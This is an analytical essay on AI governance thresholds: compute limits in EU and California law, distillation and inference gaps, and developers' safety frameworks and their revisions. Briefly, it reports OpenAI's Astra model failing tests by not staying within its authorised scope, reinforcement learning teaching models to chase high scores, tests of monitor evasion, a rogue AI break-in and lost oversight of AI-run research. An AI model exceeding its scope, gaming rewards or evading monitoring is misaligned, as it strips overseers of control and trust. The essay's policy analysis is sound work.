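Meanwhile, developers keep getting more compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Suppose that one developer's training runs grow at this rate and start at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European line:

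| Year | Compute needed to match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from year 0 | This developer's largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

By year 2 the newcomer can build a model well beyond the ones that worried the legislature, and the law still does not cover it. In year 3 its largest training run exceeds the threshold. But if the leading developer started at 10²⁶ FLOP and grew at the same rate, the leader's largest run is still a hundred times larger, and the newcomer may wonder why a law about the most advanced models applies to it.

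Whether the threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model that can do a certain kind of harm has to fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to cover only the leading developers has to rise with their budgets. Both laws are closer to the second purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and SB 53's yearly review is supposed to keep the law aimed at "the frontier". This makes the laws cheaper to comply with, but a model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous even when more advanced models exist.

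The second drift is already visible in Europe. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months. He described the threshold as based on technology that was two and a half years old. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one.

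It is harder to find out how many models have passed California's threshold. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* puts 10²⁶ FLOP several orders of magnitude above current training runs and concludes that no model meets it. The gap cannot be that large, because Llama 3.1 came within a factor of 2.6 of the threshold in 2024. Brookings also says the law already covers five to eight companies, which is consistent with no model meeting the threshold only if all of them had started a training run of that size and none had finished. Such confusion is predictable because most companies do not publish their training compute.

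### What the count leaves out

The formula 6 × N × D covers *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. After pretraining, developers now use large amounts of *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing a program and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. SB 53 counts this compute, but an outsider who knows only the number of parameters and pretraining tokens will miss it. Reinforcement learning also makes the total harder to predict. If Meta had used as much compute on reinforcement learning for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as on pretraining, the total would have been 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European threshold of 10²⁵. A developer that decided to add this much reinforcement learning halfway through a project would learn only then that the European rules applied.

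Reinforcement learning can also add a great deal of ability that pretraining measures do not register. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence of this on 4 December 2026. He was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that the industry use *pretraining loss* as a common speed limit. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' initiative"), from a Chinese technology site, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that Anthropic uses internally:

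| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is the more capable model. Kaplan adds that developers could game the loss, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards even more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed task can teach a model to pursue high scores.

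These figures are stronger evidence against using pretraining loss as a proxy than against using training compute, since a law can count reinforcement learning toward the compute total. They show that two models with similar pretraining can differ greatly in ability. How much this weakens a compute threshold depends on how much compute the extra ability took, which Kaplan's figures do not cover.

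*Distillation* is a larger gap. A developer has a strong model, the teacher, produce text and then trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate it. Suppose the teacher is the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and it writes a trillion tokens. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this uses 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses another 7.2 × 10²³. The total is about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below either threshold, although the student has learned from a model that took 25 times as much compute to train. SB 53 counts the compute used to modify an existing model, but a student trained from scratch is arguably a new one. The first version of New York's RAISE Act explicitly covered students of a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million to make.

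Finally, training compute does not include the compute used to run the model. In AISI's simulated network attack, Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the cap of 100 million tokens. For a model that uses 70 billion parameters per token, that many tokens take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the European threshold. A user can therefore get much more out of a model with very little compute relative to what was used to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a system's abilities and risks increasingly come from the software that developers build around models and the computing power used to run it, as well as from the underlying models.

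### The dispute over where the line belongs

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were each trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP"), these included some of the models that had advanced the frontier, and a few were well below that figure. If he is right, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a report on most of its new models, including some that were among the most capable in the world.

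McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, and nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed his claim. It does fit an earlier note by the researcher Ethan Mollick, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. McCandlish's claim may also be compatible with the outside estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos, because he wrote about most models and Mythos could be an exception.

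He concluded that training compute tracks the frontier less closely than people expect, since many recent gains came from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. That would make the first of the two drifts faster.

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers' models. McCandlish argues that a law relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone missed the Hugging Face break-in. Pho (2026) also reports, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not cover it. Even with a lower threshold, the law might not have covered the break-in, because it also defines incidents narrowly.

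On 30 November, David Sacks objected to the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He had complained in October that Anthropic's draft bill would cover too many start-ups. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that smaller firms and independent developers would find the costs harder to absorb than rich laboratories would. The article puts the training compute of the leading models near 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

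If McCandlish's figures are accurate, that comparison is misleading, because some leading models exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. The objection about cost is better, since a fixed amount of paperwork burdens a small company more. But Anthropic's proposal is for large developers, so a revenue test like California's would exempt most of the firms that Sacks wants to protect. His argument would be much stronger against Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which has no size test.

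McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. This makes the proposal look only slightly less self-serving, because Anthropic already tests its models and publishes the results, so another covered model would be less of a burden for it than for a company starting from nothing.

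Bertuzzi (July 2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Without a test for company size, raising the threshold is the obvious way to exempt a company like France's Mistral. But it would also exempt every other model in the same compute range, including any that a much larger company had trained efficiently.

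Lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP or raising the European one to 10²⁶ would help only for a few years. If training efficiency triples every year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP will be able to match today's 10²⁶ models in about 2.1 years, so the lower American threshold would keep covering models that capable for roughly that much longer. If training runs grow 2.5 times a year, a developer just under 10²⁵ FLOP today will pass 10²⁶ in about two and a half years, and the higher European threshold would exempt it only until then.

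### Rules based on company size

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large AI developers instead of particular models. American law already treats banks and insurers this way, because their risky products change faster than a regulator can describe them. This approach solves several of the problems above, since a large developer remains covered when it trains more efficiently, distils a small model from a big one or spends its compute on running models instead of training them. The law would also cover what a company does with a model internally before release.

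Its weakness is that, like a headcount rule, it can miss a small firm with a powerful model. A well-funded laboratory, for instance, may have no revenue in the years when it trains its first one. Legislators can reduce this problem by using several measures of size. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot initiative, lists six:

- a market value above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
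- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI
- a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, or another figure that a commission sets
- more than 500 employees working on AI

Counting money raised and money spent would cover a laboratory without revenue. To be covered, a company would also need to have systems above a capability threshold, which the commission would define, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, the rival to Anthropic's bill in Congress, also relies on company size for its strictest part. Its full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenue and spending on AI, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2*.

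Dollar thresholds also drift. California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* combined training compute with training cost and adjusted the dollar amounts for inflation. But computing power tends to get cheaper while most prices rise. If the price of compute halved, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that cost $140 million would cost $70 million and fall below a $100 million threshold. A law that requires a model to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold therefore becomes looser in two ways.

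### Rules based on tested ability

A capability test measures something closer to the hazard than training compute does, and its result doesn't depend on how efficiently the model was trained. Kaplan prefers to combine capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, figures on how much AI speeds up research, auditors who work inside the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal on 30 November. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, he wants the government to be able to block the training or use of a model whose abilities have passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

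Using a capability test as a scope threshold is circular, though, because a regulator would have to test every model to find out which developers it can require to test their models. The result also arrives after training, so it can't trigger duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft. And a developer close to the limit has a reason to run weak tests, whereas to underreport compute it would have to misstate a number that its cloud provider may also know.

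California may use compute to limit an activity directly, rather than to choose whom to regulate. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that would let the state limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own successors. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could cap how much computing power a company devotes to having AI do AI research. The cap avoids the problem of models that need little training, because it applies to the research itself. But better algorithms would let a company get more research out of the same allowance, and inspectors would have to decide which of a company's computing jobs count as research by AI.

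### Compute first, then tests

The most defensible approach is to use compute to select models for testing and to let the test results determine what happens next. The compute threshold then needs to be low, as in any simple screening test, so that it misses few models that need further testing. A low threshold is practical only if the first consequence of crossing it is mild. Requiring a company to notify the regulator and run a short set of standard tests might be reasonable at 10²⁵ FLOP, but requiring continuous outside audits probably would not be.

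The AI Act already has most of what a compute threshold needs. It presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can dispute this, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported both a new threshold and a rebuttal mechanism. Since the Act already lets developers present arguments, these experts presumably wanted a rebuttal process that would work better in practice.

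A useful rebuttal rule needs to specify what evidence is enough, such as the model failing easy tasks even with extra training and good tools. A small European company with a model just above the compute threshold could then escape the heavier duties within weeks, and governments would have less reason to raise the threshold for everyone. An efficient developer of a highly capable model would not be able to rebut the presumption with the same tests.

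The regulator also needs a way to designate dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold. It could test a sample of models below the threshold each year, starting with distilled models and those that score unusually well for their compute. A test based on developer size would also help, because a regulator can more easily track everything a few large developers build than find one efficient model among thousands. The compute threshold would still drift out of date, but this would delay the discovery of a dangerous model rather than prevent it.

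## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Compute thresholds are used to select models for testing. AI companies have mostly decided for themselves, in their safety frameworks, which test results matter and what they must do about them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months.

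The frameworks have since gained some legal force. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*), and a vague framework is harder to violate.

### From a threat to a safeguard

A safety framework links a threat to safeguards in five steps. The developer describes a threat scenario, defines in words the ability that would make it realistic, and picks tests as proxies for that ability. It then sets an early-warning score below the dangerous level and specifies the safeguards that a model with the ability must have.

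Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and to use it. No test measures this directly, and Anthropic puts no number on "significantly" or "serious".

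The policy doesn't name the tests either. Anthropic used to specify them in advance, but in October 2024 it began requiring an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The tests now appear in the system card, the technical report that comes with a model. The card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a trial in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who could also use the model scored 63 percent. Anthropic considered this close enough to its level of concern that it could not rule out the dangerous ability.

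Anthropic's policy originally included a stated margin for the early-warning score. Anthropic retested whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and it aimed to set the warning score sixfold below the dangerous level, measured in effective compute. A model that narrowly missed the warning could have four times the effective compute at the next test and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5 (6 / 4). In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to give that margin. It dropped the sixfold figure because nobody could predict abilities that precisely, and it now relies on informal estimates.

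The last step is to apply safeguards. For this threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model. These protections also have to be tested. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of that report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed. During such a gap, the public can be exposed to a dangerous ability even if the developer has correctly identified it under its framework.

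### When the tests run out

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) describes this situation as a "zone of ambiguity". The company's models now pass most of the quick, easy biology tests, so it cannot argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results.

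In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "high" in biological and chemical capability, a level it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to the system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but added the associated safeguards as a precaution.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "critical" rating, the next level up, for the hacking ability of its unreleased model Astra. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI (2026) recounts in *Path to Astra* that on 1 September Astra became the first model it placed at the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests,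 and only a small group of testers can use the model's full ability.

OpenAI released Astra even though the model had crossed the company's highest capability threshold. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model at the high level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the critical level also needs them during development. The thresholds determine what safeguards OpenAI must apply and when, so the public's safety depends on how well those safeguards work.

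It makes sense for developers to add safeguards when they cannot rule out a danger, because failing to find an ability in a model is weak evidence that the model lacks it. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the model. It is easiest to follow when the safeguards are inexpensive, and Anthropic describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable. If the next safeguard were a year's pause, a company would have a strong reason to interpret its test results as ruling out the danger.

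Anthropic acknowledges another drawback of the rule. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but "we cannot rule it out" proved a weak argument for new laws. The test also stops distinguishing between models once every new model gets the safeguards as a precaution. Its main remaining use may be to show that a weak model doesn't need them.

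### Replacing the test for automated research

Anthropic also has a threshold for models that automate AI research. It worries that they could speed up progress so much that every other danger arrives before the safeguards do. It has changed this threshold repeatedly:

| Version of the policy | What Anthropic looked for |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Success on autonomous tasks, including ones that take an expert two to eight hours |
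| 2.0, October 2024 | An ability to significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, now defined as progress in overall capabilities and not as researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A doubling that also seems likely to lead to even faster progress |

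The task suites failed in the same way as the quick biology tests. According to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026), the company judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level threshold, but found this "increasingly difficult" to establish with confidence and relied on a more subjective assessment than it would have liked. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests were saturated, meaning that models scored near the top and the tests could no longer show improvement.

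Under version 3.4, Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, the company could observe or expect progress at double both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling.

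Doubling the pace of progress squares the annual growth factor of effective compute, because two years' growth happens in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice the pace, it grows 81-fold.

Estimates of the acceleration have come close to the threshold in recent months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put it at less than a factor of 2. METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports later estimates of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the one for Claude Haiku. METR then arrived at a higher figure, 1.9, because it also counted newer models that Anthropic had not released.

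On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in a filing with the US securities regulator that the company had met the threshold. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because the card covers one model, while the filing is based on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. But anyone who read only the card would have missed the more important statement.

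### Is the pace of progress a more valid measure?

The pace of progress is a much closer proxy for the hazard than performance on a set of tasks. A model can complete every task in a suite and still barely speed up a laboratory that is short of computing power or good ideas. The new measure accounts for those obstacles, because anything that slows research also slows progress.

The clarification in April also mattered a great deal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and people may be poor judges of their own productivity. Even so, the company would already have far exceeded a threshold of doubled productivity, while its measured progress had only roughly doubled.

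The new measure still depends on benchmarks, because Anthropic tracks progress with its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores on many tests. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding as applying to "well specified tasks", which don't include choosing a good research question. If models improve quickly at what benchmarks cover and slowly at everything else, the index overstates how close they are to designing their successors.

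The estimate is also imprecise. METR's 95 percent interval for the 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. The policy relies only on Anthropic's determination, so the company can decide either way without contradicting the data.

Deciding what caused the acceleration also requires judgement. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and attributes most of it to AI. Readers cannot easily check these conclusions because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

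A more basic problem is that speed is only part of the hazard. When Anthropic revised the threshold in July, it specified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may well stay steady. But in its filing, Anthropic also warns that people may lose sight of parts of its research as AI does more of the work. That could happen at any pace, so a test based on pace can miss lost oversight. The other route to the threshold applies only once models could replace the whole research staff.

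### Whether the warning comes in time

Trends take time to appear in test scores, and the research behind a model is finished by the time anyone tests the model. Anthropic acknowledged in its November filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not. If they had, nearly four months passed before Anthropic announced it, enough time at double the pace for almost eight months of progress at the old rate.

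The words "observe or expect" are meant to address this delay, and they seem to have worked in November, when Anthropic acted on a forecast instead of waiting for more scores. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a trend. According to Zinner, the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects from them. METR lists such forecasts among the material it could not discuss.

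Measuring how research gets done could give an earlier warning. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index Anthropic introduced in September. It grades each type of work from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI does everything alone. At level 4, the model completes most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. The share of work at that level rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, while Anthropic's estimates of the pace were still below the threshold.

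The share of work that AI leads is a poorer proxy for danger, because a company could hand over much routine work and gain little speed. It would still make a good first trigger. Anthropic notes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier, more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. A rule could require an outside review when AI leads 10 percent of the work and keep the heavier duties for a measured or forecast doubling. That first threshold would have been crossed months before the announcement in November. It would also address the loss of oversight, which the pace of progress doesn't measure.

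### Version 3.0 and the promise to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that from the start this commitment meant pausing if the safeguards were not ready in time.

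Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do to keep the risk low. Anthropic no longer commits to taking the second set of measures unilaterally. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, and it has to publish a risk report every three to six months.

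Anthropic still promises to delay, but mainly in two situations. If it is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait for a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In the most likely case, where several companies are close in capability and their safety is uncertain, the policy does not require Anthropic to stop.

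Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one careful company could leave the least careful ones to set the pace. It also cites the ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company can build alone. The research organisation RAND says that one security standard for stopping the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

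Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode lists version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy among his reasons for distrusting the company, because it abandons the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list, along with a reply from Amodei, who points to costly decisions such as delaying Claude Mythos. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky defends the change, arguing that the company had always been free to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

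Karnofsky is right that Anthropic kept that option open. But a promise to stop is useful only if it holds when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic said in its announcement that it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels because it expected them to be very hard to meet alone. The critics' claim that Anthropic dropped the commitment when it began to constrain the company is therefore only slightly too strong, since Anthropic dropped it once it could see that it would.

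Anthropic's response after the threshold for automated research was met in November is a partial test of the new approach. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher safety standard rather than an incident. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. These are substantial steps, and the old policy might not have produced more. Unlike under the old policy, however, Anthropic now decides how long to wait and what is good enough to resume.

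Anthropic has met at least one of the goals in its roadmap. In February, it aimed to be able, by January 2027, to find ways around its biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that an automated system achieved this in October, based on a comparison with what the outsiders found between April and September. The goal had a deadline and a clear comparison, which most capability thresholds lack, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

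### A release that OpenAI called off

The clearest reported case of a company's own tests stopping a release is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the model to the public in October after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope of work (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

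This tested how the model behaves, whereas the critical designation for the first Astra concerned what a model can do. A company can release a model with a dangerous ability if it restricts who can use that ability, but restricting users doesn't help much if the model ignores limits. A behavioural test is therefore closer to a pass threshold, and failing it leaves a company fewer ways to go ahead.

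Giving up a planned release a month in advance is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that internal tests can affect release decisions, but weaker evidence that written thresholds can. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the next model passes until "reliably" is defined with a number, and if the company sets that number privately, it can change it without outsiders knowing.

### Twelve frameworks compared

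Stelling and colleagues examined how much companies commit to in writing by scoring the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice among the 12 frameworks for each criterion would have scored 51 percent.

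| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The second row covers how companies decide what risk is acceptable and turn that decision into thresholds. The best existing practices score far lower here than in any other row, so companies can't fix their thresholds by copying one another. They do have good examples of governance to copy, yet seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a position similar to an executive risk officer.

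Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any checkable condition. Companies often hedge important decisions, such as whether to pause development, with phrases like "may consider", and it is unclear who makes the final decision. Several companies also measure their risk relative to their competitors', so the baseline can loosen if competitors take on more risk.

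The study also found that some revisions weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

Stelling and colleagues based Anthropic's score of 34 percent on whether commitments appear in a document, not on how good they are or whether the company keeps them, so the score does not show how safe Anthropic is compared with an airline. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and their criteria follow an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. The finding about vague thresholds is more reliable than the total scores because anyone can check it by reading the frameworks. The study predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which keeps a detailed record of changes but commits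 the company to less.

### Should companies revise their own thresholds?

Anthropic's record of changes makes it possible to examine how a company revises rules that bind it. Three of the changes came at awkward moments:

- In October 2024, after completing a round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests.
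- On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting around the classifiers, not from a few employees stealing the model.
- On 8 July 2026, it ruled out counting a steady pace of progress towards the threshold for automated research. The models that METR thinks may have crossed the threshold date from a week later.

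Each change has a plausible published reason, but each also made the policy easier to comply with just as compliance was becoming difficult. Other revisions made the policy stricter, for example by adding a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and requiring the company to disclose when it redacts a report. Loosening rules at such times can be a problem even if the company acts in good faith, because its staff are more likely to notice that a rule is badly designed when it is about to constrain them.

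Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* predicts that if a model crosses a company's threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or otherwise ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as over the threshold even if it is technically below it. He would prefer them to honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count. His reasoning is sound, because an exception for harmless cases lets the company decide which cases are harmless.

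The best argument for letting a company revise its own framework is that only the company has the data. Outsiders did not know that Anthropic's tests were saturated until it told them, and a regulator that had fixed the 2023 tests in law would now be relying on tasks that no longer measure anything. Anthropic also reported crossing its own threshold shortly before a planned stock market flotation, when it had reason not to disclose it. That counts in its favour, although it made the announcement in a prospectus, where American law punishes misleading statements to investors.

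Only Anthropic has the data, largely because it decides who sees them, but METR's work shows that they can be shared. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal figures and staff and reached its own view on whether the company had crossed the threshold. Earlier, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

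That control also limits what a reviewer can do. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but redactions removed most of the best evidence from the later review of automated research. An outside reviewer who depends on the company's permission can correct an honest mistake, but it is much less certain that they could stop a company determined to weaken its standards.

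The company's knowledge is a good reason to let it propose revisions and to require it to supply the evidence for them, but not to let it approve revisions that relax its own duties. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, but the board doesn't need its consent to change a threshold. Requiring the Trust's consent to loosen a threshold would still draw on the company's expertise while preventing the company from relaxing its duties on its own.

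Anthropic may soon face this choice again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report from early November, reports that the company is considering another update to the policy, this time to preserve human control over the development of its models. An update that only adds duties needs no outside approval, but if it also redefines the threshold Anthropic has just met, someone outside the company should decide whether the new definition is better.

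## Detecting that a proxy has stopped working

Anthropic could tell that its quick biology tests had stopped being useful because its new models passed most of them. Regulators often have no signal this clear, because the test records look the same whether the systems are safe or the test no longer detects the danger. They therefore have to look for evidence that the test has failed, much of which other people hold.

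### Why a good proxy decays

Sometimes technology changes the link between the proxy and the hazard. Training compute, for example, became a less reliable proxy when developers learned to train equally capable models with less of it. A proxy can also stop working because the regulated systems change. A test of how well medical chatbots recognise emergencies may suit chatbots that only answer questions, but it misses a new way of hurting patients once most applicants offer agents that also order medicines. Scores can also get too close to the maximum to be useful. If every chatbot scores between 98 and 100 percent, the differences are mostly luck, and a threshold of 95 percent excludes nobody.

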